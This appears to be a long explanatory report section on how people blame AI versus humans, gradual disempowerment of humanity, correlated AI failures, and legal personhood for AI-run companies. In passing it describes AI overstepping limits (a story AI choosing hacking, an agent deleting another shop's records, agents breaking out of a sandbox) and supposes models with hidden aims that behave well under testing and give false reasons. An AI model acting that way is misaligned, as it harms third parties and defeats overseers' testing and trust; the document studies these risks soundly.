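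| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every row, participants blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. The difference was largest, at 40 points, for carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as much less free. In the story where the human chose to hack, participants blamed him far more than the AI that had asked for money (effect size 1.80).

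Each row compares two separately recruited groups, and the people in the third study were about seven years older on average. The wording may also have influenced the ratings. The story where Brown ordered the hacking called him "a malicious user", while the one where he asked for money called him "a user" and said the AI "took the initiative".

### Working beside an AI

Brown's AI had plainly committed a crime, but in many workplaces it is less clear who made the mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which a total of 1,801 participants read about a pair that processed loans at a bank. An internal investigation found that the pair had made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, but participants did not learn which member had caused it. Some participants read about a human working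 with an AI system and others about two humans.

Participants then rated how responsible one human in the pair was, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, they imagined being that person, and the average rating was 48 when the partner was an AI and 41 when the partner was a human colleague, a small effect (0.24). In the other three experiments, the difference was about 9 to 14 points, with effect sizes from 0.40 to 0.71, whether participants judged themselves or somebody else. It made little difference whether the pair had falsified customers' finances or only mixed up some file numbers.

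Nyilasy and colleagues describe this as an unjustified shift of responsibility to the human, since nothing in the story favoured either member. That is debatable, because people could reasonably expect more of a loan officer, who has duties to applicants that software does not have. The effect may still be unfair to an officer whose manager requires her to follow the software's recommendations.

### Where the machine's share goes

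A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and studied what happened to the blame they had put on the AI system. Each juror judged two of four cases. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a shop's records on the same server. In the other three, a scammer used a fan's fake recordings to invent a kidnapping, a dieter damaged his kidneys by fasting, and a chatbot leaked an unpublished novel.

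The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors faulted the AI more often when it had clearly contributed to the harm. It received some fault in 37% of verdicts on the deleted records, but in only 10% of verdicts on the diet. Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

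A friend of an author uploaded the author's novel to a chatbot. The chatbot later reproduced parts of it for strangers, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. The table shows how one juror divided the fault.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Friend (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
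| The juror's second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under a rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, the author could have claimed up to $90,000 if the company had taken over the AI's share. After the second verdict, he could claim up to $75,000.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". It occurred in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, assuming the company should take over the AI's whole share, but in only 27% when counting just the blame beyond a proportional increase. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors moved blame towards victims and users, because the higher one includes jurors who scaled up their first answers in proportion. But every juror learned that the AI could not be at fault, so the study cannot separate the effect of learning this from that of reconsidering the case. In a later round, Nguyen and colleagues explained legal thresholds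 at which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received, and few jurors changed their answers enough to cross them.

Carro and Lagnado found a related effect when they added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants judged that the developer had caused the hacking about as much as the AI had. Their ratings of the AI stayed much the same, while their ratings of the user fell. In another study, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame then fell from 50 to 28, though he had done the same thing.

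Carro and Lagnado say these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible. The results show that people are willing to blame somebody, but a survey cannot answer Matthias's question, which was whether anyone deserves the blame.

### Why the results seem to conflict

People seem to receive less blame when an AI is involved in the bank-hacking stories, but more responsibility in the loan stories. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared a human with an AI in the same story, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who worked with an AI to one who worked with another human. A loan officer could blame the software more than herself and still accept more responsibility than she would if she worked with a human colleague. In the first loan experiment, participants with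 an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 48, still slightly below the middle of the scale.

Perceived autonomy may explain much of the rest. Carro and Lagnado told participants whether the AI had chosen the crime or followed orders, and participants blamed it more when it had chosen. The loan stories didn't specify this, so participants may have assumed that software follows instructions and that the human could have overruled it. The mock jurors also disagreed about how much autonomy an AI has. One thought an AI had some freedom to act despite its deployer, while another wrote that an AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

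However, autonomy does not fully explain how people assign blame. If it did, the AI that chose its own goal should have been blamed more than the one that chose only the method, but it was not. People may care mainly about who chose the wrongful act. In the loan experiment that measured perceived autonomy, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify the responsibility they had assigned.

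Seeing a mind in the AI explained less. Nyilasy and colleagues found that it did not account for their effect, and among the mock jurors, attributing agency or feelings to everyday AI systems was at most weakly related to blaming the AI (correlations of about 0.1). Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when the AI has broad delegated authority. That would be a good test, especially if the experiment also included pairs of humans.

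### What invented stories can show

Short stories let researchers change one detail and see how that affects the ratings. They show that descriptions matter, which is relevant to any lawyer or press officer who has to describe an AI system. But they are a poor guide to how much blame a real person will get. Carro and Lagnado stated as fact who had decided what, whereas in a lawsuit the two sides would argue about that, with expert witnesses and incomplete records.

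The mock-jury study came closer to a trial because its participants learned a simplified legal test of fault. But they all had university degrees, worked alone and never heard a lawyer. Real juries deliberate, so a juror who wants to blame the software may have to defend that view to eleven other people. Trial records don't show how much jurors would have blamed the AI, because it is not a party to the case.

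The loan experiments have a similar limitation. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the effect was strong enough to overcome people's usual tendency to protect themselves, but participants risked little by accepting responsibility for an imaginary mistake. A real loan officer might lose her job or her bonus.

### Whether calling a system an agent lets people off

Treating an AI system as an agent can make it easier to overlook the company behind it. One mock juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records because it had not checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame its maker separately. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. If the finding that the user was blamed less when the AI had two components holds in real cases, a company could take advantage of this tendency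 by describing its product as a team of independent agents.

A vague instruction may shield the person who gives it from blame. Brown's blame fell by 37 points when he asked for money instead of ordering a theft, although the word "malicious" may account for part of that drop. A manager could likewise ask for low prices and leave the method to the assistant, much as people did with the dial in the die-roll experiments. The manager may then benefit from the assistant's misconduct and receive less of the blame.

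People can also blame both the AI and the company behind it. When Carro and Lagnado added the careless developer, participants still blamed the AI and also blamed the developer. One mock juror assigned the AI's share of the blame to its maker, explaining, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

The law already treats human employees in roughly this way. An employee has intentions and makes her own decisions, but her employer is generally liable for the harm she wrongfully causes at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares without requiring proof that the employee was merely a tool. It treated the employer as 64% at fault, above the 60% threshold for full liability.

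## What could happen to a society that delegates widely

A court can make the furniture firm pay for illegally felled oak because there is an order, a victim and an employer to sue. Delegation could also do harm through thousands of decisions that nobody would think of taking to court. When one firm replaces its buyer with software, one person has to look for another job. If nearly every firm, ministry and newspaper makes similar replacements, people in general may have less say in how those institutions behave, even if every replacement was lawful and saved money.

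### Where the idea came from

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside described how competition could lead companies to automate more and more work, until AI systems largely ran the economy and people depended on them for basic needs.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh generalized the idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Kasirzadeh described an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have survived. For example, a country might cope with frequent hacking of its power grid and widespread distrust of the news, but be left too weak to cope with a long blackout during a disputed election. Most earlier writers had imagined a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent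 system seizing control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped the final shock. In their account, people lose their influence over institutions through many separate handovers to AI, each of which may look reasonable. The argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI will reduce that need.
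3. Competition rewards organisations that hand decisions to AI.
4. The handovers become hard to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power. According to the notes to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's, people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

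### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Shops stock coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to build schools. Cultures depend on people too, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may matter more than the more visible ways to influence them, such as voting and boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

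Being needed does not guarantee that people will be treated well, since slave owners needed their slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things to people they needed, and claim only that the need set some limit on how badly those people were treated.

People can also do well without being needed. Rich democracies support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. A defender of the premise can reply that pensioners vote, that they have working relatives, and that taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. Oil money offers a partial test, because it lets a government rely less on taxing its citizens. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Apparently, good institutions that are already in place can survive when a government comes to depend somewhat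 less on its citizens. But Norway's government still needed workers and civil servants, so its history does not show what would happen if it needed neither.

### Could AI make people dispensable?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over decisions as well as tasks, leaving displaced workers no better job to move into. Calculators, by contrast, took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers become more valuable while the remaining tasks still require them, and lose that value as those tasks run out. If the model is right, rising wages would be little reassurance that workers will stay valuable.

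Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would not by itself change where this process ends, but a halt in AI progress would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If machines never became good at nursing or plumbing, for instance, nurses and plumbers would keep their bargaining power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious economic objection. When people stop earning wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines, not to the machines themselves. Suppose a country earns £100 billion a year, of which £60 billion goes to workers and £40 billion to owners. If AI then raises the total to £1,000 billion and eliminates wages, the owners, who are all human, receive all of it. The notes add that even if AI systems somehow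 earned wages, governments could take more than half of those wages in tax.

The objection shows that humanity as a whole need not lose its income. But a family with no shares or land would have nothing unless the owners shared their gains or a government made them. The notes accept that wealth would probably become very concentrated.

Owning something is also different from deciding what happens to it. A woman whose software manages all her investments may never learn what she owns. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to delegate such choices, and suggest that some AI systems may in effect own themselves, like the company that buys timber for itself. They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment would be relative if human income doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, because people would be richer than ever but their share of all income would fall from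 100% to 2%. It would be absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until families could no longer afford a home or heating.

### Does competition force the handover?

Suppose one furniture maker's software buys oak whenever the price dips, even at night, while a competitor's software waits for the purchasing manager to approve each order. If the savings are large enough, the competitor will have to give up her approval or lose customers. Expectations can speed this up, because owners who think software will do all their buying in five years have little reason to train an apprentice buyer now. When the five years are up, they will have no trained buyer to turn to instead of the software.

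Keeping people in their jobs may not be enough to keep important work in line with human values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how a chatbot can distort a user's picture of reality or her judgments about what matters. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone despite such distortions, the work could drift away from those values.

However, competition takes place within rules. Airlines compete fiercely, but regulators still require airliners to have two pilots. The notes on LessWrong also raise the question of how the process could disempower the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies. These leaders, perhaps a few dozen people, deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and honest AI systems would warn them that they were about to lose control.

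The same notes then offer a reply meant to be as convincing as possible. It describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People who let AI systems pursue worthless projects gain an advantage over their neighbours, so they come to believe that the projects are worthwhile, and they choose AI systems that play down the danger. More cautious people keep some control, but over a shrinking share of the world's resources. The scenario assumes that the AI systems are at least slightly untrustworthy. Without that assumption, the notes put the disempowerment of everyone at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is good, because competition is a much better explanation of why ordinary people might lose influence than of why everybody would.

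### Could people take the decisions back?

A gradual process leaves time to notice a problem, so the notes on LessWrong suggest postponing much of the work on it. People will understand the problem better once it appears, will have strong reasons to solve it, and may have capable AI to help. Voters could also elect a government that taxes AI profits or requires human decisions, even if nobody needs their labour.

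Kulveit and colleagues reply that each defence depends on another institution that is changing too. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but by then the state may get most of its revenue from AI companies, which can use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that an institution has a reason to remove human judgment if it regards it as slow and expensive, and that the loss becomes permanent once people can no longer contest decisions. The furniture firm could have a smaller version of this problem if it had closed its purchasing department and its former buyers had lost their skills.

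This makes a reversal harder, but not impossible. Governments have broken up monopolies and nationalised railways against the wishes of rich owners. But they had officials and police officers to carry out the orders, and a government that also relied on AI companies for that work would be in a weaker position.

### Many decisions that fail together

Suppose that a good job applicant applies to five employers, and that each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the five programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject her is

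$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrong rejections per applicant is the same in both cases, at 0.5, so an employer that checked only its own error rate would see nothing unusual. But with a shared model, the same unlucky people are shut out everywhere.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that employers who share an algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. Real employers would ask for different things, so their errors would overlap only partly.

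In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and delaying hospital operations. The update was not an AI system, but it shows how a single product can cause failures in unrelated organisations. A shared system is often easier to repair, because one correction can reach every user. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff still had to restart many computers by hand.

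### Power for those who own the systems

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet government. Commanders of the special forces that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Seizing or abusing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. Software that did whatever its owner asked would remove that obstacle.

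Power can also shift without anyone trying to seize it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates an assistant that helps one person in a small grid world while a bystander pursues other goals nearby. When the assistant could intervene directly, it reduced the bystander's power to affect events in 96% of the generated worlds if it tried to infer and serve the user's goal, and in 27% if it tried to keep the user's options open instead. For example, an assistant that moves a box out of its user's way may block somebody else's path. The simulations cannot show how often this happens outside a grid world, but a landlord's AI agent could have a similar effect on tenants who negotiate with it without an agent of their own.

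### When nobody can give the reason

The school district in Houston, Texas, used to score its teachers with a private company's formula, based on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The company kept the formula secret, so teachers could not check their scores for errors. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim that this denied them a fair procedure to go to trial, and the district settled.

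The reasons for a decision are useful even to the people it goes against. A shopkeeper who learns that the council refused her licence because of a fire exit can fix the exit, appeal, or vote for councillors who would change the rule. If she learns only that a model gave her application 41 out of 100, she can do none of these things with much confidence. An explanation written by a language model would not help her if it had nothing to do with the score.

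Human officials also hide their reasons and invent better-sounding ones afterwards, and a simple published formula can be more open than a committee. The danger is therefore greatest where the system is too complicated or too secret for anyone to check, and where the office using it no longer employs anyone who could explain its decisions.

### A political conflict over whether AI has interests

When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. The company restored the model for paying customers within days. These users mostly wanted the model back for themselves, but others might make the same demand for the model's own sake.

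Such a dispute would be hard to settle because there is no agreed test for whether a system has interests. If a city proposed to shut down an old AI system that many residents talked to, one side might see this as saving electricity and the other as killing a neighbour. Either side could be wrong, so a society could mistreat beings that matter or give up money and public safety for software that feels nothing. Companies would also have a stake in the answer, since a rule against shutting a system down would protect the income it earned. In the scenario in the LessWrong notes, more people come to believe in AI rights, partly because the belief justifies handing over more resources.

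### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

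Experts estimated how much harm each risk they knew about would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

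One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", on which 127 of the experts claimed expertise. The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. People might then feel disempowered, become unable to shape a fulfilling life, or grow "cognitively enfeebled". The definition therefore applies to governments that let software run their ministries as well as to individuals who let a chatbot run their lives.

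This risk was not among the five that experts rated most severe if everyone carried on as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

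It was also not among the five risks that experts most often put in their personal top three. But the panel gave every risk on the list, including this one, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even if practical precautions are taken. These figures are probably too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

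The ranking is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short time for a slow process, and people can more easily imagine a $100 billion cyberattack than quantify lost influence. The list also splits the scenario into several entries, two of which, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, are in the top five.

Experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. One, citing gradual disempowerment, estimated a 10% chance that loss of agency would end in catastrophe if everyone carried on as usual. This expert thought users were primarily responsible for preventing it. Another thought the developers of general-purpose models were primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much freedom users keep. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to "just turn it off". Saeri and colleagues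 think that better evidence could settle many disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility are largely about values.

The panel was also divided over whether AI has goals. Some experts thought AI systems that pursued goals of their own could quickly cause a catastrophe, while others thought present designs made this implausible. Experts also disagreed about whether the question on the welfare of AI systems was about harm to the systems or to people, and Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

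### Which of these harms need machine intentions

Most of these harms require only that software has power over something important. The political conflict could arise without such power, because people could fight about the interests of a chatbot that decides nothing.

| Harm | What it requires | If systems had aims of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Widespread delegation and competition | Much worse, because owners could not rely on their systems |
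| Many decisions failing together | Many users of one model | Worse, because copies might share an aim and act on it together |
| Concentration of power | Capable systems under the control of a few | Uncertain, because a system might turn on its owner or refuse a harmful order |
| Loss of public reasons | Decisions that nobody can explain | Worse, because a system might give false reasons on purpose |
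| Conflict over AI interests | People who disagree about whether AI matters morally | The dispute would be better founded, but not necessarily calmer |

If AI systems had aims of their own, this would matter most for the risk of gradual disempowerment. The most persuasive objections to the argument for that risk are that owners keep their income and that leaders can ask honest AI advisers to warn them. Both assume that AI systems serve the people they work for. If a system managed a pension fund partly for its own purposes, the fund's owners would still legally own the money but lose much of the benefit.

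Correlated failures could be harder to catch in testing if AI systems had hidden aims. Ordinary mistakes happen whether or not anyone is watching, so testing can reveal them. But a model with a hidden aim might behave well during tests, and thousands of copies might then misbehave in the same week.

### The costs of delegating too little

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic warning system instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. An overworked air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed him, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The rules at the time did not state clearly enough which instruction took priority. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the warning system.

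Refusing to delegate can also waste scarce expertise. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with over 100,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists would examine each scan. Compared with the usual practice of two radiologists reading every scan, this approach found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so delegation alone may not explain the improvement, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. But a health service that insisted on two readers per scan would use a great deal of its doctors' time and might also miss tumours.

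The harm from leaving decisions to people is easy to overlook. When software wrongly rejects a planning application, the applicant can blame the software, but when an official takes eight months to approve a good one, a family may simply live somewhere worse in the meantime. Some officials also take bribes or favour their friends, which was the reason Albania's prime minister gave for wanting software to judge public tenders.

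The LessWrong notes go further and suggest that it could be "a grave mistake" to withhold control from AI that is more competent than people and reliably on their side. They compare letting people decide in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison is fair about competence if the AI is that good. But a parent's authority ends when the child grows up, and other adults can step in before then if the parent abuses it. People who handed their decisions to AI would also need a point at which its authority ends, and someone able to step in before then if the AI abused it.

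## Whether AI systems should be legal persons

Some politicians want to make AI accountable by giving legal standing to the companies it runs, so that courts could fine those companies and governments could close them. Others have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because lawyers use "person" in two senses.

### Two kinds of legal person

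A baby is a natural person from birth, and the birth certificate only records that fact. A company is a juristic person and begins to exist when somebody registers it. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a state can dissolve a company because the state created it, but that a human being still exists if the state withholds a birth certificate.

A registrar will register a company without asking whether it has a mind. Agencies sell ready-made "shelf companies" that have no staff, customers or plans. Such a company can own a warehouse from the day it is registered, even though it cannot yet intend anything.

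Juristic persons also have fewer rights than humans. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) lists voting, holding office, owning property, opening bank accounts and freedom of religion among the powers of persons. A furniture company can own property and open a bank account, but it cannot vote or become mayor. A legislature could therefore let an AI-run company own timber without letting it vote.

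An AI system may be able to run a company without any new law. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern suggested that someone could form a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. But *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a 2023 paper in *Science* which argued that the laws of several states don't clearly stop an AI from running a company. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, now wants Delaware to allow it explicitly.

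### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced in the *Financial Times* a bill for "non-human corporations". AI agents or robots would run these corporations and "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", and the corporations would not need human shareholders.

The bill itself is more modest. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14, which defines an "automated company" as one that carries on its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The definition concerns staffing, not ownership or whether the software has a mind. A law professor who helped write the bill told CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

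CNA also reported that every automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. The bill includes a more autonomous form, the decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on rules written into shared software and lets its members vote with digital tokens. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even this form needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed.

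So the furniture firm's owners could not simply abandon their timber company in Argentina. It is less clear how much the administrator would matter. Someone paid to be the administrator of 500 such companies would satisfy the wording of the rule but could do little to supervise them.

The bill went to the Senate, where the government expected to have enough votes. El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* reports that the first committee hearing, in June, ended without a committee report. CNA found in July that no company had yet committed to an investment connected with the bill.

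### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, has a draft law for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AIC could, at an AI agent's direction, own and sell property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The agent would have to log its actions.

The agent may run the business, but each AIC would have a single member, either a human or another company, who must keep enough capital in it. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* explains that the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member failed to do so or used the AIC to break the law or commit fraud.

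AICs would at first exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own rules, committee and administrator. Organisations would have 30 months to apply. The word "sandbox" is unfortunate, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a technical sandbox in the same month that Delaware announced its plan. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, said that the two differ like "a firewall and a fire code". He is right, but a regulatory sandbox is of little use until its requirements are written down. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, complained that the state had given few details of how the sandbox would work or whom it would admit.

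The plan's origin is also awkward, because its two public authors are Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and Nay, whose company, Norm AI, builds software that applies laws and regulations to AI agents. Delaware declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm AI. Legislators may take up the draft when they return in January 2027.

### Laws against AI personhood

At least three American states have moved in the opposite direction. The table lists their laws separately from an Ohio bill that would go further.

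| State | Measure | What it provides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 (2022) | AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment cannot become persons | Enacted |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 (2023) | The legal definition of "person" excludes AI | Enacted |
| Utah | House Bill 249 (2024) | No government body may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI | Enacted |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 (2025) | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood, marriage, property and company office | Introduced in September 2025 |

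The three enacted laws also exclude animals and parts of nature, and legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes as about chatbots. None of the laws clearly forbids a company run by an AI, because the legal person is the company, not the AI. If a Delaware AIC sued a customer in Utah, a judge would have to decide whether to treat it as an ordinary out-of-state company or as an AI that had acquired personhood through the company form.

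Ohio's bill would settle that question for Ohio companies by barring AI from managing them. The bill also declares AI nonsentient, which is odder, because a legislature can decide how courts must treat a machine but not whether the machine can feel.

The Future of Life Institute coordinated a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that rules out legal personhood for AI systems. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes a companion principle that AI must not become "a liability shield" for whoever deploys it. The post suggests that this fear explains the ban on personhood.

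### Would personhood make AI easier to punish?

Milei and others who favour AI-run companies think that legal standing would make AI easier to control. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. AI agents will do business whether or not the law recognises them.
2. Without legal standing, an agent has no assets of its own that a court can take.
3. A registered company has assets, so a court can fine it, and the state can dissolve it.
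4. So registration gives the public more control over AI agents.

Most people who work on AI agents would accept the first premise. The second is true but matters less than it seems, because an agent usually has an owner whom a court can hold liable. If the purchasing assistant orders illegal oak, its orders bind the furniture firm, and the firm can pay. Registration adds a useful defendant only when no owner can be found, such as when an agent trades from an account that nobody claims. But owners who want to stay hidden have little reason to register. Argentina's government has conceded this about decentralised organisations. It told CNA that anonymous ones may operate outside the new rules without the legal benefits.

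Harari objected to Milei's announcement, arguing that giving AI too much power may reduce corporate accountability. This risk is clearest when there is an owner to sue, because an AIC would put a company with limited funds between the victim and the owner. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described this danger in Delaware's plan as "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answered that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. Both could be right, since a rule can clearly assign liability to a company that has no money to pay damages.

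The third premise is weaker for AI than for people. Dissolving an ordinary firm breaks up the group that did the harm, and a court may also ban its directors from running another. But if a state dissolved the timber company, its owner could register a new one the next day and give the same assistant the same instructions. Fines influence a firm because its owners and managers dislike losing money, but there is no reason to expect a language model to dislike it unless somebody has made its decisions depend on profit. The member of an AIC would bear the loss from any fine, up to the amount she had put in.

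Critics of corporate power object to the comparison with companies. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights would resemble corporate rights much more than human rights, and that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. American companies have been free to spend money on election campaigns since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010. An AI-run company would presumably have the same freedom unless its charter or a new law removed it.

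### What an AI-run company stands to lose

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes an economic argument out of the worry about empty bank accounts. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces Zucca's summary of the argument. He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability, under which an owner can lose only what she put into the company, and asks whether she would still take enough care.

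Suppose an AI-run company sells industrial chemicals. Each year there is a 1% chance that it sells the wrong one and causes £10 million of harm, so the expected harm is £100,000 a year. If the company holds only £100,000, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is £1,000 a year. A safety check that removed the risk for £20,000 a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the owner far more than it saved them.

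A regulator might respond by requiring every AI-run company to hold £100,000. That would not help, because new companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose that a careful owner starts with one company that holds £10 million and could pay for all the harm. She then divides the money and the work equally among many companies. The overall chance of an accident stays at 1%, but only the company that made the sale has to pay for it. If *p* is the chance of the accident, *H* the harm, *W* her total capital and *n* the number of companies, then

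$$\text{owner's average loss} = p \times \min\left(H, \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

| Companies | Capital in each | Owner's average yearly loss | Victims' average unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| 20 | £500,000 | £5,000 | £95,000 |
| 100 | £100,000 | £1,000 | £99,000 |

The owner has left all her money in the companies and changed only how much of it any one victim can reach. Making her merge a few of the smallest companies would not be enough, because victims would still bear 95% of the cost, as the middle row shows.

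People split up businesses in this way long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run a man down. The company that owned it had two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000, and the company's owner had ten such companies. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. Each of his companies needed vehicles and drivers, but an AI-run company may need little more than a registration form and a login.

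Zucca's second objection is that many AI-run companies would use the same model. An insurer that covers 100 unrelated companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year, can expect about one claim a year. If a single defect would make all 100 fail together, the average is still one claim a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of 100 claims at once and needs enormous reserves. The model's developer is best able to prevent the disaster but pays only a small part of the cost under present liability rules.

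Capital rules borrowed from insurance might not reward a developer for making a rare shared failure less likely. These rules typically require a firm to hold enough money to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared failure with a 0.4% chance of happening each year falls entirely within that 0.5%, so reducing that chance to 0.1% would not lower the capital required.

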